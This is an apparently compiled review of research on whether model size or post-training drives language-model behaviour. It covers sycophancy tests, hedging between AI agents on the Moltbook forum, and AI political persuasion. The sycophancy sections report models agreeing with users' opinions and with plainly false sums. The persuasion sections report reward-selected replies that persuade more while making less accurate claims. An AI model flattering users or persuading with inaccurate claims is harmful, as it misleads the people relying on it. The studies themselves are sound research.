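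Comparisons across developers give mixed results. *SAGE* (2025) reports no apparent trend in safety as size increases, but clear differences between model families, with Llama 2 the safest. For harmful programming requests, *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.27 between size and harmful answers. Squaring this figure suggests that size accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation, and the models also differ in many ways other than size.

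*Phare* (2025) tested how models respond when a user implicitly seeks approval for potentially harmful behaviour. Some small models did worse than their larger counterparts, but many did as well or better. Newer models also tended to do better than older ones of similar size, and a later version of DeepSeek V3 did better than the original. This suggests that training is a cause, although model generations can also differ in their pretraining.

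### Sycophancy: both factors pushed the same way

Anthropic's second study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), included tests of sycophancy on questions with no correct answer, drawn from politics, philosophy and research on language processing. A user reveals an opinion, for example by describing their politics, and then asks the model to choose between answers. If the model chooses the answer that fits the user's opinion more often than it would have without this information, it is adapting to the user.

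The tests covered internal Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that sycophancy in these tests increased with model size, and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Chang and Bergen also cite the study for the finding that larger models are more likely to repeat political views from the prompt.

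Wei and colleagues, at Google, asked whether the pattern held for other models and at larger sizes. They ran the same tests on PaLM, a base model, and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, at 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, and on the base and instruction-tuned versions of a second 62B model. Each set of questions had 1,000 examples.

Sycophancy rose with size in both families. Wei and colleagues report an increase of 19.8 per cent (apparently percentage points) from PaLM 8B to 62B and 10.0 per cent from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning increased it at every size, by an average of 26.0 per cent at 8B. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the users, the models no longer favoured the answers those users would have chosen, so the increase came from responding to the user rather than from a prior opinion.

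Here too, which cause has the larger effect depends on the range of sizes compared. If the figures are percentage points, the recipe effect at 8B (26.0 points) is larger than the size effect from 8B to 62B (19.8) but smaller than the one from 8B to 540B (29.8).

Ability may also account for part of the size effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models could be better at working out which answer matches a user's description. A small model might have the same tendency to agree with a liberal user but be less able to identify the option a liberal would choose. The models also had to choose a lettered answer, so the tests show which side they took but little about how they would express agreement in a longer conversation.

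To test models on questions with a correct answer, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the false sum, models of every size tended to agree too, including those that had rejected such sums before.

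The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour with a small amount of extra fine-tuning. They took examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims, such as whether a film review is positive. Each prompt included a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, but the right response depended only on whether the claim was true. For each model, they removed claims the model could not already judge correctly. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction-tuning data and trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8B model and six hours on 512 chips for the 540B model.

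On the opinion questions, this reduced sycophancy at every size, by 4.7 to 10.0 per cent. The reduction at 8B was 8.8 per cent, about a third of what instruction tuning had added. The effect on the false sums was much larger but depended on size. The larger models now rejected almost all of them whatever the user said, while the 8B model agreed with every one. Wei and colleagues think the 8B model may have been guessing whether the training claims were true, in which case removing the ones it got wrong would have achieved little.

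The same procedure therefore corrected the large models and made the small one worse. The training data was not exactly the same for every model, because the researchers removed a different set of claims for each one to try to match the data to that model's knowledge. A more serious limitation is that they did not test the models on correct sums. A model that had learned to disagree with every sum would have scored perfectly, although nothing in the training data obviously encouraged this.

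Wei and colleagues also mention that ChatGPT and Bard, then the public chatbots of OpenAI and Google, showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. If so, large size and post-training do not always produce sycophancy, and the content of the post-training matters. Later work also complicates the direction of the size effect. On questions with a correct answer, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that size is the main influence and that instruction tuning often makes small models less robust and large ones more robust.

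### No general ranking

The four experiments do not establish whether size or post-training matters more overall. In the InstructGPT experiment, size accounted for most of the differences in ability scores, while post-training accounted for most of the differences in which outputs people preferred. The effect of size on truthfulness and resistance to red teaming depended on how the models were trained. Larger size and post-training both increased sycophancy on questions of opinion.

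Most of these experiments also compared models with post-training to models with little or none, which is about the widest difference in post-training that researchers can test. People choosing between two chat models face a narrower difference. The closest early evidence on that choice comes from the FLAN and T0 comparison, which used only one size, and from Google's extra fine-tuning, which had opposite effects on the false sums at 8B and at the larger sizes.

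## Hedging in two-agent conversations

In their 2026 study of hedging, Zhang and colleagues compared post-trained models with one another, which early experiments rarely did. They had models reply to each other in short exchanges and counted the replies that contained hedging. As a control, they also used pairs of models with the same post-training recipe but different sizes. They concluded that post-training recipe affects conversation more than model family does, and that size matters no more than family.

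### How the exchanges worked

Each exchange started with a post from Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, describes it as a Reddit-style platform for AI agents, where people can take part only through their agents. The posts came from a snapshot that Zhang, Chu and colleagues collected between 28 January and 17 February (*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, 2026). One model wrote a first reply to the post, and a second model, or another copy of the same one, answered that reply.

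The main corpus has 940,000 exchanges between 11 models from four families, usually with 10,000 posts for each pairing. Another 1.6 million exchanges use four models built on one base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They are Meta's instruction-tuned version, Tülu 3 after DPO, Tülu 3 after DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by reasoning distillation. Every ordered pairing of the four, including each model with itself, replied to 100,000 posts.

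All four Llama models have 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain any difference between them. The size pairs are needed for the comparisons across families, because Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B differ slightly in size and in other ways.

### Counting the hedges

The detector is a list of 18 words and phrases, including "perhaps", "might", "I think" and "not sure". A reply counts as hedged if it contains at least one of them, so a confident answer with one "maybe" counts the same as a hesitant answer with ten.

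The software ignores capitalization and matches phrases even inside longer words. "I think" therefore also matches "AI thinking", a likely phrase on a site for AI agents. Similar lists for detecting repairs and challenges to an earlier message have worse problems. "Incorrect" is on the challenge list and "correct" is on the repair list, so the word "incorrect" triggers both. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) detects hedging more strictly, by matching only whole words and ignoring a marker if a word such as "not" appears shortly before it.

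For their main measure, Zhang and colleagues scored only the final paragraph of each reply. Reasoning models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers argue that other participants in a real system would see only the conclusion. They applied the same rule to models that don't do this.

They then compared replies to the same posts using McNemar's test. Suppose a model replies to 10,000 posts under two conditions, and it hedges on 1,200 posts only under the first and on 700 only under the second. The hedging rates differ by 500 in 10,000, or 5 percentage points. The test uses only the 1,900 posts where one reply hedges and the other doesn't, and checks whether chance could plausibly split them so unevenly. Because every post appears in both conditions, the difference can't arise from one condition having more posts that invite caution. With 100,000 posts, however,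 even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so its size is more informative.

### Size, recipe, family and runtime setting

The gaps in hedging between first replies were as follows:

| What differs between the models | Gap in hedging rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Size, with the same recipe | at most 8.2 |
| Post-training recipe, within a family | 5.8 to 76.5 |
| Family | 1.3 to 23.4 |

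Model size changed hedging by at most 8.2 points, so it is unlikely to explain the largest gap between families, which was 23.4 points, but it could explain the smallest ones. The largest gap between sizes was also bigger than the smallest gap between recipes.

The models have only about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't cover much larger models, such as those with 70 billion. One size pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, may understate the effect of size because Meta pruned the smaller model from the larger one. The control also assumes that size affects hedging similarly in every family, but size affected safety scores differently in Llama and Qwen.

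The fourth factor is the runtime setting, such as whether a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B, which has a thinking mode that users can switch without changing the weights. The largest effect was 7.85 points, almost the same as the 7.58 points for the largest effect of changing the recipe among Qwen models of similar size. But both figures are for repair, which the researchers consider exploratory.

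Thinking mode also caused missing data. When Qwen3 in this mode was paired with a Llama or Gemma model, between 27 and 30 per cent of cases had no text to score because Qwen3 had used up its token allowance on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left these cases out. Counting them as unhedged would lower the hedging rates for those pairings by about 4 to 5 points, which is as large as some of the differences in the study.

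### What counts as the reply

The largest gap in the table depends heavily on how much of the reply is scored. When the detector reads only the final paragraph instead of the whole reply, the 76.5-point recipe gap shrinks to 19.5 points. The four Llama models show the same thing in their second replies, here averaged over all the partners they replied to:

| Model built on Llama 3.1 8B | Hedged, whole reply | Hedged, final paragraph |
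|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 32.4% | 24.0% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| R1-Distill | 93.3% | 22.2% |

R1-Distill hedges far more than the others by one measure and slightly less by the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it hedges a great deal in the body of its replies but not in its conclusions. Its reasoning is long and full of phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", and the detector counts a reply as hedged if it contains just one of them. Whether this counts as conversational behaviour depends on whether the other participant sees the reasoning.

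The final-paragraph column also contains good evidence that post-training affects hedging in ways unrelated to reasoning. Meta's version and Tülu 3 after DPO are both ordinary chat models with the same base model and parameter count, but Meta's version hedges 13.6 points more often. This difference is larger than the 8.2-point size effect, although that figure comes from first replies. The last stage of Tülu's training changed the rate by only 0.2 points.

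### The partner effect

The result that Zhang and colleagues emphasise most is an 18.22-point gap in how often R1-Distill hedges when it writes the second reply, depending on which model wrote the first. This gap measures how much R1-Distill's hedging depends on its partner's recipe. To measure the effect of the speaker's own recipe, we would instead change the model that writes the second reply.

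R1-Distill hedged in about 34 per cent of final paragraphs when replying to a copy of itself, and in about 16 per cent with the partner that drew the least hedging. Its average over all four partners was 22.2 per cent. If each partner contributed about the same number of exchanges, the average over the other three was about 18 per cent, and those three rates differed by at most about 7 points. The headline result therefore requires R1-Distill on both sides of the conversation.

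Zhang and colleagues compare the 18.22-point difference with gaps between families and find it larger than any in their controlled set of models. That difference isn't comparable with the size figure of 8.2 points, which is a difference between two models replying to the same post. A comparable test of size would measure how R1-Distill's hedging changes when its partner is a 3B model instead of an 8B model with the same recipe. In the main corpus, where they compared the largest recipe and family contrasts directly, the two were closer, at 10.4 points for recipe and 7.5 for family.

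The partner effect on hedging did not reappear in the second set of models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hedged in 19 to 20 per cent of its second replies whichever partner it had. The detector was especially unreliable on these texts, so it could have missed an effect. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training on mathematics, so comparing it with the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, unlike the Llama experiment, does not hold the base model fixed.

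Given other studies, some partner effect is unsurprising. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that two models make increasingly similar grammatical choices as they talk. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports on debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a style particular to that model, while debates between different models usually ended in a style between those of the two models. In R1-Distill's conversations, one hedged reply may similarly make another more likely.

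The text a model replies to can have an effect even larger than 18 points. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, GPT-5.4 used words of repair in 40.9 per cent of replies when it could see a challenge to its earlier comment. When the researchers replaced the challenge with a comment of the same length on a related topic, the same model used them in 7.3 per cent.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether the partner effect depends on model size, but for aspects of style other than hedging. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and Llama (1B to 70B) continue conversations written by people. They then measured how closely each reply matched the previous turn in length, vocabulary and the use of function words such as pronouns and articles. Instruction-tuned models generally matched their partner less than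 base models did. Larger models also matched slightly less on most measures, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Those tests pooled the two families, however, which hides an interaction in the Gemma models. For everyday conversations, the function-word scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were:

| | Smallest model (1B) | Largest model (27B or 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, base | 0.579 | 0.566 |
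| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 0.570 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.540 | 0.528 |

Instruction tuning lowered the Gemma score by 0.009 at 1B and by 0.073 at 27B. Size made little difference to the base models or to Meta's instruction-tuned models. The Gemma pattern also appeared in film dialogue, but not in radio interviews. These results suggest that a partner's influence can change with model size under one post-training recipe and barely change under another, though none of them concern hedging.

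### How reliable the word list is

To check the detector, Zhang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judge 10,000 replies from each of three sets of exchanges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the two methods agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For hedging, kappa was 0.70 on a set of mixed model families, 0.38 on the Llama models and 0.14 on the Qwen models. For comparison, *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, another study of conversations between models, reports an average kappa of 0.78 between two judging models.

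If the detector and the judge each labelled 30 per cent of replies as hedged, they would agree on 58 per cent by chance. A kappa of 0.70 would then mean that they disagreed on about one reply in eight, and a kappa of 0.38 that they disagreed on about one in four. Agreement is therefore much worse on the Llama exchanges that produced the 18.22-point result, where kappa is 0.38, than on the set where it is 0.70. The judge may also be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues left a check by trained people for later work.

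The paired test removes some of this error. If the detector misses the same share of hedges for every model, the measured differences between models shrink, but no false ones appear. But if it makes more mistakes on one recipe than on another, some of the measured gap may not be real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Distill may write "perhaps" and "I think" because its training text contained them, without having a greater tendency to qualify its claims.

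Some evidence suggests that hedging words are a poor sign of doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates performed hesitancy from genuine signs of uncertainty and finds that performed markers are about twice as dense in language models' text as in people's. The density was almost the same for human experts and non-experts.

The detector's earlier validation doesn't establish that it detects hedging accurately. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, people checked the lists for challenges and repairs but not the one for hedging, and only 13 of that list's 18 entries also appear in the later study's list. The results for challenges also suggest that such lists work less well on text by AI agents. GPT-5.4 confirmed 66 per cent of the detected challenges on Reddit but only 22 per cent of those on Moltbook.

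Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a few words were responsible for the results. They removed the ten cues whose frequency differed most between families and repeated the comparison on the main corpus. The largest recipe gap fell from 10.4 to 6.5 points and the largest family gap from 7.5 to 4.6. Both gaps shrank by more than a third, but the recipe gap was still about 1.4 times the family gap, which makes it less likely that a handful of phrases made the recipe gap the larger one. The check is less suited to finding words that particular recipes favour, because the researchers chose the cues by how they varied between families.

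### Choosing a panel of models

The practical question behind the study is how to choose several models to debate or judge each other's work. A common approach is to take one model from each family and assume that they will behave differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how different a panel's first replies were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two models with cue distributions P and Q, it is

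JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero if the two models use the cues in the same proportions and grows as they differ. If we considered hedging alone, for example, models that hedged in 20 and 40 per cent of replies would have a divergence of about 0.035 in units of bits. Zhang and colleagues used challenges, repairs and hedges together, and averaged the divergence over every pair in a panel of three:

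| Panel | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.034 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 after DPO, R1-Distill | 0.251 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 after DPO, Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 0.005 |

The panel of models with different recipes is about seven times as diverse as the panel drawn from three families when it includes R1-Distill, but only about a seventh as diverse without it. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and attribute the advantage to recipes that produce distinct cues, rather than to mixing recipes in general.

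The third panel is a hard test of whether training recipes add diversity, because two of its members differ only in the last stage of training. The second panel may exaggerate the effect of recipes. Its average of 0.251 probably also reflects R1-Distill's written-out reasoning, since the modest differences found in final paragraphs would be unlikely to produce such a high figure. If the other members of a panel never see that reasoning, much of the extra diversity would be missing from the discussion. More varied wording also doesn't necessarily lead to better debates or judgments, which the researchers did not measure.

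### Roles, topics and closed models

To test whether the differences came from leaving the models without a role, Zhang and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with every model told to act as a thoughtful sceptic, using 10,000 posts for each pairing. R1-Distill's hedging still varied by 14.79 points depending on its partner. The largest repair gap was about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. In other pairings, the role instructions themselves reduced hedging by 15 to 17 points in Llama's replies and raised it by 13 or 14 points in Qwen's.

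The ranking also held within each of the three Moltbook communities with the most data (general, introductions and agents). Recipe had the largest effect, then family, then size, although family and size were sometimes about equal. Absolute hedging rates varied by 20 to 30 points between communities, so the topic can matter as much as the choice of model.

They also ran smaller experiments on closed models, with 3,000 posts for each pairing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, hedged 6.2 to 7.1 points less often than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged about 2.6 points more with extended thinking, but this could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). Reasoning training therefore does not push hedging in one consistent direction. The Claude comparison holds the weights fixed, but OpenAI has not published the size of either of its models, so the gap between them can't be attributed to post-training alone.

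Tests of a different behaviour have the same problem. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) measured how often models declined to respond when someone challenged a forum post. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 points across nine communities, but the gap was 3.3 points in a forum about building computers and 50.3 in one for idle thoughts. Closed models declined more often when a challenge was publicly visible than when it was hidden, while open-weight models did the reverse or showed almost no difference. But three of the four open-weight models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the fourth had 20 billion, whereas the paper puts the closed models above 200 billion, so the difference could come from size as easily as from how the developers trained them.

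## Political persuasion

Studies of hedging have mostly compared small models, or closed models of undisclosed size. Research on political persuasion covers a much wider range of sizes, because researchers gave the same chat training to base models of many sizes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe three experiments with 19 models and 76,977 participants. They conclude that the persuasive power of near-future AI will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from scale.

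### Measuring persuasion and scale

Each participant, a UK adult, rated their agreement with a political stance on three scales from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a model that the researchers had told to argue for the stance. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The 707 stances covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation.

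The persuasive effect is the average final rating in this group minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For example, if the control group ends at 50 and the people who talked to a model end at 59, the effect is 9 percentage points. The figure of 76,977 counts some people more than once, since only 42,357 individuals took part in the experiments.

All the models were told to persuade, so the results reflect how well they can persuade more than how inclined they are to do it. We might therefore expect size to matter more here than it does for hedging.

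Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the amount of computation used in pretraining, not by parameter count alone. For the open-weight models, their figures follow the formula

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 720 × 10²¹ operations. Qwen1.5 32B, trained on 4 trillion, comes to 768 × 10²¹. The two models count as almost equal in scale even though one has four times as many parameters. A tenfold increase in scale can mean ten times as many parameters trained on the same amount of text, or about 3.2 times as many parameters trained on 3.2 times as much text.

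### The return to scale

The persuasive effect rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of scale, but the slope depended on who had done the post-training:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in computation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Given one common chat tuning | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Tuned by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

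The models with common tuning are better for comparing sizes. They started as Qwen1.5 and Llama base models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned each on 100,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. The developer-tuned models include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers used different, mostly undisclosed methods, so a larger model may also have had post-training that made it more or less persuasive. Their position on the scale is also uncertain, because the computation figures for closed models are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 rests on remarks by industry insiders.

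The common ladder mixes two model families. Its smallest models are all Qwen and its largest is a Llama, so part of the slope could reflect differences between the two companies' pretraining. The regression has a separate baseline for each experiment but not for each model family.

The flat slope for developer-tuned models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only seven models, counting two versions of GPT-4o separately, and its interval barely includes the 1.83 points found on the common ladder. In a direct test, the slopes differed by 1.39 points, with an interval from about 0.11 to 2.71, which barely excludes zero.

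The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. GPT-4.5, which probably used more than five times as much computation, moved them by 10.51 points, and Grok 3, with about twelve times as much, by 9.05. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the GPT-4o versions across every condition of the third experiment, including some in which a second model helped to choose the replies. They found a gap of 3.50 points, which they attribute to post-training. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the size of either version, so outsiders can't confirm that only post-training changed.

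The researchers use the slope for all models to predict that ten times the computation of current frontier models would add 1.59 points and a hundred times would add 3.19, and note that both increases are smaller than the GPT-4o gap. That conclusion seems fairly safe for a tenfold increase, but for a hundredfold increase it depends on which slope is used. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase would add 3.66 points, slightly more than the gap.

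### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two methods designed specifically to increase persuasion. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B with each method alone, with both and with neither, so this experiment also crossed model size with training.

One method was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.26 points on average, too little to distinguish from zero. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.32 points.

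In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their headline claim that post-training increased persuasion by as much as 51 per cent probably comes from this result. The average gain over both sizes was only 2.32 points, so the 405B model presumably gained less. That would mean the reward model's effect depends on model size, but the inference is weak because the figures are rounded.

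Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could make small open models highly persuasive. Their result only partly supports this. The reward model picks among the small model's replies without changing its weights, much like the rejection sampling in Anthropic's red-teaming study. The reward model was also a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the system that matched GPT-4o included a version of it. Fine-tuning the small model, which would have produced a persuader that could run alone, had almost no effect.

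The reward model increased persuasion much less in models that developers had already tuned. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

### Percentages and points

Prompting also had a sizeable effect. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while the others suggested strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving many facts. The prompt asking for facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views,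 were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

The difference of 2.26 points is the 27 per cent increase in the study's headline. Both headline percentages are relative to a starting effect, so they are much larger than the change in points. They also can't be compared directly, because the starting effects differ:

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
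| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | about 6 | about 3 | about 50% |
| Reward model, average of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, developer-tuned models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | 3.14 | 36% |
| Prompt asking for facts instead of plain prompt | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Ten times the computation of current frontier models (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |

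A 3-point gain is an increase of about 50 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B but would be only 28 per cent for a frontier model starting at 10.6 points. The 51 per cent gain is also the largest of several, which averaged 32 per cent for the open models and 6 per cent for the developer-tuned ones.

The effect of scale looks larger in a comparison of the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B used about 50 times as much computation as the 8B model. On the common ladder, that difference predicts a gain of 3.1 points, about as much as the 8B model gained from the reward model.

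### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful methods worked largely by adding more information to the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count checkable factual claims and found 466,769 in more than 91,000 conversations. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

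The number of claims explains the reward model's effect less well than it explains some other results. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. It must also have selected for something else, such as better arguments or a more suitable tone.

To check the claims, the researchers used another version of GPT-4o with access to web search, which rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Accuracy generally fell where persuasion rose:

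- The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- Asking the newer GPT-4o for facts reduced the accurate share from 78 to 62 per cent.
- The reward model reduced accuracy in the open models by 2.2 points.
- Supervised fine-tuning did the opposite, raising accuracy by 4.9 points without a detectable gain in persuasion.

Size had a different effect from these methods, as larger models on the common ladder were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among developer-tuned models, that pattern disappeared. In the second experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, while the rate for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower. A developer's post-training can apparently cancel the gain in accuracy from a larger model.

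The false claims themselves probably did not persuade people. When told to invent information, Llama 3.1 405B made slightly more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, less persuasive. Models may simply make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly.

### Single messages

An earlier experiment tested the effect of parameter count more directly. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 adults in the United States each gave their views on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Most first read a message of about 200 words written by one of 24 models, while a control group read nothing. The study first appeared in 2024 as a preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*.

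Of the 24 models, 22 were open base models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. The researchers fine-tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and responses. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, for which the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters because the developers had not published the sizes.

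Persuasion again rose with the logarithm of size. Between models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the fitted difference in points is

size effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

with an interval for the slope from 0.65 to 1.87. Doubling the parameter count therefore adds about 0.9 points and a tenfold increase adds 2.9, whatever the starting size. Going from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters is worth as much as going from 70 billion to 140 billion, which takes ten times as many extra parameters. This is what the researchers mean by diminishing returns. The slope held up when they adjusted for model family, which makes it less likely that the mix of families produced the slope on the common ladder in the later study.

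The two slopes are also broadly consistent. If training text grows in proportion to the parameter count, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the computation to train, and the conversation study's slope implies an increase of 3.7 points. If the amount of text stays fixed, computation grows only tenfold and the implied increase is 1.8 points. The single-message figure of 2.9 lies between these, although the studies differ in country, topics and format.

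Predictions for much larger models depend heavily on which curve is fitted. The straight line on the logarithmic scale predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Hackenburg and colleagues then tried other curves and found that one that levels off fitted best. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point at 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points at 30 trillion. But the curves predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.40 for the best-fitting curve and 1.47 for the straight line, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling.

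### Completing the task

A small model may fail to persuade because it doesn't write a usable message at all. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on three yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the spelling, punctuation and grammar mostly correct?
2. Is the message about the assigned policy?
3. Does it argue for the assigned side?

The total, from 0 to 3, is the task completion score. Models averaging 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and persuasion rose steeply as scores rose from 2.5 to 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored a perfect 3. Message length, readability, and the amounts of moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion.

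The effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for task completion. If task completion explains the effect, larger models were more persuasive in large part because they completed the task more reliably, and making the large models even larger would add little because they already completed it perfectly.

However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn that it cannot establish the cause. Task completion rises so closely with size that adjusting for completion may also remove other benefits of size. The score also has a low ceiling, because a weak argument and a brilliant one both earn 3 points if they are legible, on topic and on the correct side.

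In the conversation study, frontier models that could all write coherently still differed by several points, which suggests that basic competence is not the whole explanation. Larger models may also follow instructions about style more closely. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request.

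The single-message study also included a pilot that held size fixed and varied post-training. It compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from a different public instruction dataset, with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The four did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. With 2,325 participants, the pilot could easily have missed a gap of two or three points, but it provides no evidence that one kind of ordinary chat training makes a model much more persuasive than another. The larger differences in the later study came from selecting replies for persuasion and from whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o.

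### Small slopes over long ranges

Whether scale or post-training matters more again depends on the range of scales compared. Over the full ranges tested, scale had a larger effect than any of the post-training changes. The common ladder in the conversation study spans a roughly 5,000-fold increase in computation. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, that amounts to 6.8 points, about twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. In the single-message study, the fitted line rises by 8.7 points between 70 million and 72 billion parameters.

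Few people would choose a 70M model for political persuasion, though. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B with the same chat tuning, the slope predicts a difference of 1.7 points, less than the gain from asking for facts. The researchers' conclusion holds best for choices like this one and for the next step beyond the largest models.

### Newer models against human experts

The frontier models in the conversation study were the most advanced available in May 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, against crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The models were more persuasive than every group, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points in the first experiment.

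These results add little direct evidence about size. The developers have not published the models' parameter counts, and the main analysis does not compare the models by scale. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for frontier models in the earlier study. This increase does not show that larger models are more persuasive, because every model now had the prompt asking for facts and the debaters had chosen the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively.

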